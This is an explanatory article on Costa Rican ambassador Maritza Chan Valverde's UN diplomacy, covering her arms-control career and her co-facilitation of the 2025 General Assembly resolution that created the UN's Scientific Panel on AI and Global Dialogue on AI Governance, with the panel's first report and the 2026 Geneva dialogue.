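# Maritza Chan Valverde's UN diplomacy on AI governance and autonomous weapons

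## Who is Maritza Chan Valverde, and what can a UN ambassador do?

Maritza Chan Valverde is a Costa Rican career diplomat who served as her country's Permanent Representative to the United Nations in New York from August 2022 until 2026. A Permanent Representative is the ambassador who heads a country's mission to the UN and speaks there on the government's instructions. In 2025, Chan Valverde and Spain's ambassador, Héctor Gómez, led the negotiations among UN member states that created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence and a dialogue among governments on AI policy. She also chaired the UN's disarmament committee in 2024–25 and spoke for Costa Rica on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

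### From speechwriting to arms control

Chan Valverde came to AI from arms control. According to the United Nations' *Ambassador Maritza Chan*, a profile on the Costa Rican mission's pages, she started in 1998 as senior speechwriter to Costa Rica's president. From 2002 to 2009 she worked in Washington, first at the embassy and then at the mission to the Organization of American States. She moved to the UN mission in New York in 2010 and was Costa Rica's lead negotiator on the Arms Trade Treaty until 2015. She then held posts in San José and Washington before returning to New York in March 2020 as deputy to the ambassador. The government of President Rodrigo Chaves promoted her to ambassador in August 2022. According to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials*, she was the first Costa Rican woman to hold the post since the country signed the UN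 Charter in 1945.

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates cross-border sales of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. In 2006, Costa Rica and six other states brought the idea to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. States first tried to settle the text at conferences where a single delegation could block it, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria did so. Supporters then took the text to the Assembly, where no state has a veto, and it passed within days with more than 150 votes in favour and three against. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Appoints First Woman Ambassador to the UN* (2022) called Chan Valverde's part in the treaty negotiations crucial, though she was the lead negotiator for only one of more than 190 countries.

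She was then vice-chair of a UN working group on the safe storage and control of ammunition in 2022–23. In June 2024 she was president of a two-week conference that reviewed the UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms. The delegations agreed on a final document by consensus.

Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, and its 1949 constitution forbids a permanent one, so it depends heavily on other states following rules. When Nicaraguan troops entered a disputed strip of land at the mouth of the San Juan River in 2010, Costa Rica went to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2015 that the land was Costa Rican. Gun violence gives small states in the region a more everyday reason to care about weapons. In October 2023, Jamaica's representative told a UN committee, on behalf of the 14 members of the Caribbean Community, that most homicides in the Caribbean involve illegal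 firearms, although the region neither makes nor exports them (United Nations, *First Committee 18th meeting*, 2023). Costa Rica does not belong to that group but probably has much the same interest in what arms exporters do.

An ambassador can also gain influence by presiding over committees. Costa Rica has about five million people and little money or force to bargain with, but its ambassador can do this as well as one from a great power. The United Nations' *Informal Summary Concluding Palaver Tree Dialogue Future of Multilateralism* reports one speaker's view that any Permanent Representative, from a big country or a small one, can be a catalyst for change. Some participants wanted ambassadors to chair more committees and processes. Costa Rica used this route in 2017, when its ambassador in Geneva, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the negotiation of the treaty banning nuclear weapons.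 All the nuclear-armed states stayed away from those talks, which is the weak point of the strategy. A country with no arsenal gives up nothing by calling for disarmament, and it has little to offer the countries that would have to disarm.

### How a General Assembly resolution comes about

Most resolutions start with one government or a small group writing a draft and circulating it. Other delegations propose changes in informal meetings, and those that like the result co-sponsor it. One of the Assembly's six main committees then takes up the draft. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security. All 193 member states sit on it, so a draft that passes there nearly always passes in the full Assembly some weeks later.

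The ammunition project is a good example. The Assembly set up the working group by resolution, and the group met four times in Geneva and New York. On 9 June 2023 it agreed, without a vote, on a framework of 15 objectives and 85 measures meant to stop ammunition from exploding in storage or reaching criminals. Germany and France then drafted a resolution for the Assembly to adopt it. By 23 October the draft had 45 co-sponsors, and the group's German chair, listed in the UN record as Mr. Von Wittke, asked the First Committee to support it and thanked Chan Valverde for "remarkable and dedicated work" on key parts of the text. The Assembly adopted the framework that December.

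If no delegation asks for a vote, the chair declares a draft adopted by consensus. Some states may still dislike the draft, but none objected strongly enough to request a vote. When there is a vote, a draft passes if more states vote yes than no, and abstentions aren't counted. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on questions it lists as important, including recommendations on peace and security.

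Under the Charter, the Assembly can recommend almost anything to states but can compel them to do very little. The ammunition framework consists of political commitments that governments promise to carry out but no court can enforce. Von Wittke told the committee that regions could turn these commitments into legally binding instruments. A treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that join it. The Assembly adopted the text of the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, and ten years later the European Union's representative was still urging the remaining states, in the First Committee, to join.

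The Assembly has real power over how the UN itself is run. It sets the budget, divides the bill among the member states, gives tasks to the Secretary-General and creates new bodies. It relied on that power in the 2025 resolution on AI: it could set up a panel of experts and call governments to a meeting, but it could not oblige any government or company to act on the results.

### Ambassador, chair, co-facilitator

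Chan Valverde appears in UN documents in three roles, and her statements in each role are evidence of different things.

As ambassador, she argued Costa Rica's case. In Chan (2025), *Questions for the panel on mandate implementation*, for instance, she spoke as Costa Rica's Permanent Representative to a working group on how the UN carries out the tasks that states give it. The co-chairs of such a group have a different job, which includes asking delegations what they want. In a United Nations transcript, one of the group's two co-chairs lists possible outcomes, from pledges to resolutions, and then tells the delegations, "you need to tell us your level of ambition for reform".

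The First Committee elected Chan Valverde as its chair on 6 June 2024 for the Assembly session that opened that September, according to the United Nations' *Maritza Chan Valverde (Costa Rica) Chair of First Committee*. The election was by acclamation, meaning without a ballot. The mission's profile calls her the first female Permanent Representative to chair the committee; Mona Juul of Norway chaired it in 2006 as a deputy. The chair opens meetings, keeps the list of speakers, applies the rules of procedure and puts drafts to the vote. Much of this work is timekeeping, as when Lithuania's Mr. Paulauskas, then the chair, began the October 2023 meeting with the problem of fitting 205 speakers into four days. He reminded delegations that they had five minutes each when speaking "in a national capacity" and seven when speaking for a group.

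A chair who took sides would soon lose members' trust, so another member of the delegation argues for the chair's country. The chair has some influence over pace and tone but does not write the drafts. The First Committee approved dozens of drafts under Chan Valverde in the autumn of 2024, including one on autonomous weapons, but their content should not be credited to her. Offices of this kind also pass from country to country. Maritza Chan's *Costa Rica Concludes ECOSOC Vice-Presidency with Bureau Handover* describes how Costa Rica's term as a vice-president of the UN's Economic and Social Council ended in 2025 and the seat went to the Dominican Republic, the next member from the Latin American and Caribbean group.

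The Assembly uses co-facilitators when it wants an agreed text and no single government should control the draft. The Assembly's President appoints two ambassadors, commonly from different regions. The United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 80th session* records a typical case from September 2025, when the ambassadors of Kenya and Albania were asked to lead preparatory meetings and produce an agreed document for a review of UN policy on the information society. Co-facilitators hear what each delegation wants, write a first draft, collect objections and revise. Near the end they often send out a text with a deadline and treat silence as consent. Writing the draft gives them more influence over wording than a committee chair has, but only within what the large groups of states will tolerate, because one serious objection sends them back to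 the draft or forces a vote. Philémon Yang, then President of the Assembly, gave Chan Valverde and Gómez this role for AI.

Her statements are therefore weak evidence of what she privately thinks. A speech as ambassador is evidence of Costa Rica's position, a chair's remarks mostly concern procedure, and a co-facilitator's draft is evidence of what two people thought the membership would accept. The campaign to make the Costa Rican economist Rebeca Grynspan the next UN Secretary-General shows how far an ambassador's position is the government's rather than her own. The United Nations' *Letter dated 3 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* (2026) formally presented Grynspan's candidacy during Chan Valverde's tenure. By September the country had a new president and a new ambassador, Boris Marchegiani, who argued for the same candidate in Costa Rica's annual address to the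 Assembly, according to Q Costa Rica's *Costa Rica calls for Rebeca Grynspan to lead the UN* (2026).

The line is less clear in practice. An ambassador who knows a technical subject better than anyone at the ministry may help write the instructions, and Chan Valverde probably did on arms control, though the public record does not show where. Her personal commitments are easier to find on other subjects. On her International Gender Champions page, *Maritza Chan-Valverde*, she promises to mentor at least six women a year in fields such as international law and disarmament.

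### The replacement in 2026

Laura Fernández succeeded Chaves as president in May 2026 and presented her government as a continuation of his. At the end of that month, a press release announced Marchegiani, a tourism businessman, as the next ambassador in New York. He was the largest contributor in 2025 to the party that brought Fernández to power, according to El Financiero's *Rodrigo Chaves criticó el 'botín político' con las embajadas*. The release also announced the appointment of two of Chaves's former ministers as representatives to the UN in Geneva and to the Organization of American States. El Financiero noted that when Chaves took office in 2022, he accused the previous government of treating embassies as political spoils.

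Fernández defended the choice at a press conference on 3 June. *¿Por qué Laura Fernández nombró en embajadas a personas sin carrera diplomática?* (Herrera, 2026) reported her saying that most of Costa Rica's envoys were career diplomats and that she would name outsiders only as an exception, where a post needed more delicate handling. She was blunter about New York, saying the country had seated people at the UN who were still debating "gender ideology", pronouns and same-sex marriage. She wanted to turn away from those debates and from the 2030 Agenda, the UN's set of development goals, and no longer wanted Costa Rica in forums on rights and diversity. She described Marchegiani as a specialist in energy. La Nación's *Laura Fernández defiende nombramiento de donante del PPSO, Boris Marchegiani* also presented the appointment as a change of priorities.

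In these remarks, as reported, Fernández did not name Chan Valverde or mention AI. Part of the complaint fits Chan Valverde's work. In 2025, she and Cabo Verde led the UN's Commission on the Status of Women to a consensus declaration on the thirtieth anniversary of the Beijing conference on women's rights. But she did that as ambassador for Chaves's government, which Fernández says she is continuing. Nothing on record suggests that the AI negotiation or the work on autonomous weapons influenced the decision.

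The appointment drew criticism at home. *Sociedad de futuro embajador ante ONU adeuda ₡6,9 millones a la Caja* (Mora, 2026) reported that Salvador Padilla, an opposition legislator, objected to Marchegiani's lack of multilateral experience. The foreign minister, Manuel Tovar, answered such doubts in an interview, *Canciller* (Villalobos, 2026). He said that Marchegiani was a mathematician with an American doctorate and that his view of the world matched the foreign policy Tovar and the president were pursuing.

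No public record gives the date of the handover. Mora still called Marchegiani the "future" ambassador on 25 June 2026, and La Nación's *Boris Marchegiani sería quien pronuncie el discurso de Costa Rica* described him as the ambassador on 26 September, so the handover most likely happened between those dates. UN Photo's *Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Pays Farewell Call on Secretary-General* shows Chan Valverde saying goodbye to Guterres in an undated photo. Marchegiani was still ambassador in late November, when he responded to Republican members of the US Congress who wanted Washington to veto Grynspan (Villalobos 2026, *Embajador ante ONU defiende candidatura de Rebeca Grynspan*).

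No new post for Chan Valverde has been announced either. Tovar said in July that the ministry was reviewing its career diplomats' qualifications and would fill the remaining positions within weeks. Chan Valverde is a career diplomat, so she could have been given one of those positions.

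## How was the 2025 AI resolution negotiated, and what did Chan Valverde argue for?

The plan for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI predates Chan Valverde's involvement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body of experts in 2023. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed both the panel and the dialogue, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. That September, at a summit in New York, states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating both. They left open how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what the dialogue could produce.

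In November 2024, Yang, the Assembly's President, gave Chan Valverde and Gómez the job of settling this, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators* (2025). They had until the Assembly's session ended in September 2025. Their countries belonged to the two large groups that were likely to disagree. Spain is in the European Union, and Costa Rica is in the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks at the UN jointly with China.

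### The drafts

The two ambassadors chaired the first consultation on 17 January 2025. Iraq, speaking for the coalition, said that the dialogue needed "a strong intergovernmental foundation", meaning that governments should lead it (G77, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). Two weeks later the co-facilitators sent out a letter listing open questions about size, selection and outcomes (UN, 2025). They invited companies, campaign groups and individuals to an online session on 18 February, where each speaker had three minutes. On 28 February they issued a summary of what they had heard, and on 19 March they issued the first full text, called the "zero draft".

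The timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve meetings with member states between January and mid-June, five of them on the zero draft. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quoted that draft paragraph by paragraph in its comments (ICC, 2025). The draft differs from the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on most of the points that mattered to delegations.

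| | Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Final text, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 20 experts, plus an advisory committee of 40 | 40 experts in one body |
| Selection | Secretary-General appoints the 20; Assembly elects the 40, with equal seats for each region | Secretary-General recommends all 40 after an open call; Assembly appoints them |
| Panel's work | Assessments that include its own analysis of capacity gaps and model biases | Synthesis and analysis of existing research |
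| Military AI | No exclusion in the operative paragraphs | Outside the scope of both bodies |
| Result of the dialogue | Co-chairs' summary | Co-chairs' summary, and later consultations on "common understandings" |
| Money | UN agencies' capacities and voluntary contributions | Existing resources and voluntary contributions, which must be public |

### Who picks the experts, and what may they study?

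The G77 wanted a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments are the members, elect the leadership and approve the summaries line by line. On 19 February it proposed that government representatives form a plenary and elect a bureau, and that independent scientists staff the working groups. When the co-facilitators suggested a selection committee instead, the G77 replied on 14 March that it "strongly rejects" the idea. It argued that a panel needs political legitimacy, which governments supply, as well as scientific credibility.

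European states wanted less government control. In their *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (Latvian Foreign Ministry, 2025), the Baltic countries called for civil society, scientists and companies to take part in both bodies, and for the dialogue to meet within an existing forum. The EU said at the adoption that it had prioritized the panel's scientific independence throughout.

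The zero draft proposed two committees as a compromise between the two sides, one appointed by the Secretary-General and the other elected by states. The ICC liked the committee of 20 because it was small enough to move quickly. Seven digital-rights organisations and three academics objected to the elected committee because they feared it could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings (Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025)). They also asked that members keep disclosing conflicts of interest after their appointment, and the final text requires this.

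In the first revision, on 15 May, the co-facilitators merged the two committees into a panel of 40. An appointment committee of 20 would choose the members, with states electing half of that committee and the Secretary-General naming the rest. CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy for civil society groups, describes another addition in its *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a "Plenary on AI" in which governments would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work. No published draft came closer to the IPCC model. The second revision, which the UN (2025) dates to 4 June, dropped the appointment committee and the plenary, the standing body through which governments could have steered the panel's work. The Secretary-General would instead recommend a "closed list" of 40 for the Assembly to appoint, which gave governments the final say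 on membership. The word "closed" was later removed, but the procedure stayed.

The G77 also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where research on developing countries was lacking. The ICC, a business lobby, wanted the text to rule out new research altogether. From the first revision onward, the drafts limited the panel to existing research. The ICC therefore got most of what it asked for on this point, though other delegations may have wanted the same.

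The exclusion of military AI broadened over successive drafts. The second revision only described the Global Digital Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain. The third, published by the UN (2025) on 24 June, applied the limit to the resolution, and the fourth extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The G77 had asked for both bodies to keep to sustainable development, which is consistent with the exclusion, but its statements don't mention weapons, and the drafts don't identify who asked for the stricter wording. Chan Valverde was chairing the First Committee, on disarmament, during the same session in which she was helping to create a panel that would have no say on autonomous weapons.

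### Capacity, money and the last six weeks

On 17 June, the digital-rights group Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2025) reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft under negotiation. They wanted arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The draft mentioned this subject only as "capacity gaps", in a list of topics for discussion.

A week later, the third revision had a full clause on access to AI applications, computing power and skills, and a new paragraph on how UN agencies should help. It increased the panel's updates to the Assembly from one to two a year. It also made voluntary contributions public, which met much of the G77's demand in March for transparent funding. The timing suggests that these changes were a response to the refusal to support the earlier text.

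The Secretary-General has to support both bodies from existing resources, and Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that the office serving them would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. Publishing the donors' names makes any influence they have easier to spot, but it doesn't replace the money if a donor leaves.

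The result of the dialogue was the hardest point to settle. The G77 wanted policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. The ICC preferred an exchange of experience without haggling over wording, and the rights groups did not want governments to use the dialogue to negotiate further regulation. The co-facilitators tried one formula after another:

- a declaration for the Assembly to adopt (15 May)
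- a chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact (4 June)
- a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance (24 June)
- a declaration that governments would negotiate before the 2027 review (17 July)

The proposal for a separate resolution proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

Chan Valverde and Gómez sent a letter with the fourth revision (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). They called the text the "final draft" and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day to object.

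Someone almost certainly objected to the UN's fourth revision (2025). The attachments to the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) include a fifth revision dated 1 August, and the final text differs from the fourth on points that delegations had disputed for months. It replaced negotiations on a declaration with consultations to agree "common understandings". It also restored two provisions that the fourth revision had left out, one requiring the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from governments and the other limiting the panel to two members per nationality. This looks like a trade, since the G77 counted both a role in nominations and a clear outcome for the dialogue among its core priorities, and it did better on nominations.

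Yang submitted the draft to the UN General Assembly in his own name, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq told the meeting that the G77 had been flexible but that nobody should mistake this for a willingness to give up its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the agreement showed that the UN still mattered in such a fast-moving field. The United States did not request a vote on the text, although that same morning it demanded one on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. The UN's meeting summary records no American statement on AI.

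The 193 states agreed on who would study AI and where they would discuss it, after removing most of what might have committed them to anything further. Rahimi-Midani (2025) overstates this agreement in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* by writing that all 193 had reached consensus on how to govern AI.

### The case for including every country

Chan Valverde has said little publicly about civilian AI in her own name. A biography from the UN Association's New York chapter calls her a prominent advocate of "governance frameworks" for AI. As Costa Rica's ambassador, she appeared on International IDEA's podcast *Democracy and Human Rights in a Changing World* and discussed the consensus on AI and how small states shape global agendas. Most of the written argument is in papers that she and Gómez issued as co-facilitators.

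The clearest evidence of their views is their summary of 28 February 2025, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They wrote that the world "urgently needs to inclusively assess" the effects of AI, and proposed "active measures" to make developing countries' participation effective and equitable. Because the paper summarised consultations, neither idea was necessarily their own. The G77 welcomed the line about active measures, but in the final text it became only an appeal for donors to pay for travel.

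The advisory body's 2024 report contains the best-known figure used to argue for inclusion. It looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none, most of them in the Global South. The count leaves out regional agreements, and some of the seven initiatives came from groups that not every country could join. It shows how few countries took part in writing the early texts, but not whether those texts had much effect.

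Some of what the missing countries need is very basic. According to the UN's announcement of the co-facilitators' press briefing on 10 July 2025, *At General Assembly, Member States strive to enhance global governance* (2025), about 2.7 billion people lacked access to the opportunities of the internet. In the negotiation, the G77 asked for connectivity, skills, and fellowships like those of the IPCC. A year later, Guterres contrasted the hundreds of billions of dollars in private AI investment with the "trickle" reaching many developing countries, as quoted in Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

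The other worry is that developing countries could come to rely on foreign AI systems, including some trained on their own national data. The South Centre, a research organisation that these countries run jointly, warned of this in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). A government that buys AI from abroad and has few experts of its own has to trust the seller's account of what the product does. An independent panel could help with that even if its reports are not binding.

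Giving every country a vote is less new than its supporters suggest. UN publicity for the launch, in Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), promised all 193 members a seat at the table "for the first time". But the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China, and every member could take part in both. The dialogue adds a regular meeting, but whether a delegation of three or four diplomats can use it as well as the United States or China depends on staff and money, which the resolution doesn't provide.

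### Can the UN govern what a few states and firms build?

The United States objected a month after the adoption. At the launch of the dialogue in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, no other country pushed back. When the Assembly later voted on the panel's members, the American delegate said that authoritarian governments might influence such international bodies and complained that the selection was not transparent (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*).

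Kratsios's words would fit a regulator better than these two bodies, because the panel's reports have to be "non-prescriptive" and the dialogue cannot make rules. The worry about authoritarian influence has a stronger basis. Chatham House noted that China had worked with the G77 on the Global Digital Compact and promoted state-centred governance and strict sovereignty. In the 2025 talks, however, the drafts moved away from that model. They dropped the government plenary, and the panel's members serve as individuals.

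A second objection is that UN resolutions on AI will be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China pulls back. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this argument. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are indeed mostly in those two countries, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes.

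The South Centre replies that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how AI is governed. China made a similar point at the launch, warning against "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Both arguments are about fairness, and they don't show how other countries would make an American or Chinese company change anything. On rules for training and releasing the strongest models, the sceptics are probably right. Including more countries is more useful where ordinary governments do have power, for instance over what their hospitals and police forces buy, because they can use shared evidence in those decisions whether or not the United States cooperates.

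### How much of this was Chan Valverde's work?

On 13 October 2025, Chan Valverde briefed member states on what Costa Rica had learned from chairing and co-facilitating UN negotiations. She covered effective practices and persistent challenges, according to the UN's *Remarks by Permanent Representative of Costa Rica to Member States* (2025).

In the AI talks a few months earlier, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández had followed the usual pattern of consulting, drafting and revising. When the sides still disagreed, they wrote compromises, which they called "bridging proposals" in their letter of 4 June. Several of their ideas failed, but they could withdraw one within weeks and try another without losing either side.

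Both ambassadors signed these letters, so we can't tell from them which ideas were Chan Valverde's and which were Gómez's. In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Foreign Ministry called the two ambassadors' leadership key to the consensus, though it was praising its own diplomat. Latvia's foreign minister, Braže (2025), speaking for the EU that September in *EU statement high level multi stakeholder informal meeting*, thanked Spain and Costa Rica and commended the ambassadors and "experts", presumably the less senior diplomats who go through a text line by line.

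The G77 thanked both co-facilitators, but it called Kenya's delegation, which had negotiated for the group for eight months, "instrumental". Kenya and the G77 probably did more than either co-facilitator to strengthen the language on capacity-building. The UN Secretariat's visible role was practical, such as managing the speakers' list at the online session. Yang's office took the text through its last stage in August, but the papers don't show who wrote the final compromise.

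## What did the resolution create, and how has it worked so far?

The 2025 AI resolution is four pages long and has twelve numbered paragraphs. It links the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through a yearly report, which the Panel writes and presents at the Dialogue.

### The Scientific Panel

Under the UN General Assembly's rules, the panel's 40 members serve for three years. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a university or company, and UN staff can't serve. The membership must balance regions and genders and draw on countries at different levels of technological development. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.

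The panel must submit one summary report a year to the Assembly. It can also issue briefs on particular themes when it sees a need, and its co-chairs use their updates to the Assembly to hear delegations' views on its work.

The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like the IPCC's climate reports. The panel may tell governments what the evidence shows, how sure the experts are and what might follow from different choices, but not which choice to make. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own to reach a goal, will follow their instructions. The rule allows that finding, but it would not allow the panel to tell governments to license or ban such agents.

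The two are hard to tell apart. The same report describes what "a balanced approach to AI governance" would include, from binding laws to voluntary commitments by developers. It also calls a UN platform for talks among AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". A strict reader could call both passages advice.

The resolution's preamble excludes military AI, and the panel has followed this closely. Its report leaves out autonomous weapons, which states discuss in separate talks, and any malicious use of chemical and biological technology that concerns the military. It does mention the danger that private groups could use AI to make biological agents, but lists this among the subjects with too little evidence for confident conclusions. This division is awkward for a general-purpose technology, because a model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them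 for an army, and the panel may assess only the first use.

### How a candidate gets onto the panel

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the post was unpaid, and applicants had to send an online form and a CV of at most three pages, in English. They did not need their government's permission to apply.

Algeria's government planned to screen its scientists' applications to the UN's AI panel. The University of Jijel's *Call for applications Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* passed on a request that had started with Algeria's ambassador to the UN. It asked for at least seven applications from each regional conference of universities and ten from the national research directorate, all by 20 October. The secretary-general of the higher education ministry would validate them before they went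 to the UN. A scientist the ministry turned down could still have applied alone, but presumably without an official nomination.

A government's nomination could help a candidate, because governments' nominees are entitled to "due consideration", but the resolution doesn't define that phrase. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel repeats the phrase and doesn't show how many of the 40 members had a government's backing.

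More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 got a place. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said the choice followed an independent review by three UN bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so the review was hardly independent of the UN, though it was independent of governments. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. It included no Algerian, so the scientist's application would have ended there.

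Eight days later, the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so governments could not vote against one candidate alone. Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a large state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained, and the Assembly appointed everyone on the list.

Governments therefore have the most influence when they decide whom to encourage and nominate. By the time of the vote, they can do little about an individual candidate.

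### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, but this time it asked for one. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Two of the panel's 40 members are nevertheless American, the same number as from China and from Germany.

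Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all. Spain's representative also spoke for Costa Rica, the other co-facilitator, and offered to host the panel's first meeting in person. The United Kingdom supported the panel but wanted its members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and dealing with disagreements.

### The first report

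On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They had about four months before the Geneva dialogue. After more than 60 online meetings and three days in person, they published what they called a preliminary report. It rests on "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, which partly answers the British question about disagreements.

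The report describes an industry concentrated in very few places. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Developers have optimised current models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

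The panel also acknowledged that researchers don't yet know whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth in whole economies, or what will happen to jobs. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, such as laws, standards and company codes, and found that few come with any measure of whether they work.

Little of this was new to specialists, because the panel's task is to summarise existing research. The report centres on an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can either act on AI before the evidence is good or wait and perhaps be too late. The panel's source for this was the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an earlier expert assessment whose lead author was also Bengio. The UN version mainly adds standing, because the Assembly appointed its authors and they include scientists from Burkina Faso, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A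 ministry with no AI experts of its own may find it easier to rely on such a report than on one from a rich country or a company.

### Two days in Geneva

The resolution provides for an annual dialogue of up to two days, held alongside an existing UN meeting and alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups can take part. The President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics. The co-chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN in New York.

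The resolution lists seven subjects, including safety, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of different countries' rules. The first dialogue grouped them under four themes. *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), from the Chinese business site 每经网, lists these as opportunities and effects; capacity-building and AI divides; safe and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight.

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts total attendance at 2,200, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts it at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the panel presented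 its report in an hour-long session straight after the opening ceremony, and governments then had two hours for speeches. The resolution did not oblige them to respond to the report.

Many delegations had come with other priorities. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis of their statements by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, found a split over human rights. The joint statement of the G77 and China did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom", and Japan and Türkiye also left out human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law. The split was not simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan is rich and Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in February. The scholars thought access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

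The formal result was a summary by the two co-chairs. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, as listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
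- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

A co-chairs' summary commits nobody because the two co-chairs write it themselves, and governments don't negotiate its wording or vote on it. A delegation doesn't have to object to a sentence it dislikes, and it promises nothing by staying silent. Even a non-binding Assembly resolution is stronger, since states have at least accepted or rejected its text. In their summary, López and Tammsaar found convergence on human rights, which the largest group of states had left out of its statement. They had some basis for this, as the same states had accepted human rights as a topic in the resolution, but the judgement was the co-chairs' own. Speakers at the dialogue called for an inclusive, beneficial AI governance system, but the meeting took no decision. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building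 inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency, was therefore misleading in reporting that the dialogue itself had called for one.

Small groups of participants at a side event in Geneva concluded that UN-style AI governance had produced places to talk without showing how outsiders' input shaped the results, according to an event report by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. López had answered such complaints in advance by stressing that this was "just the first Global Dialogue" and that the work would continue in New York, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

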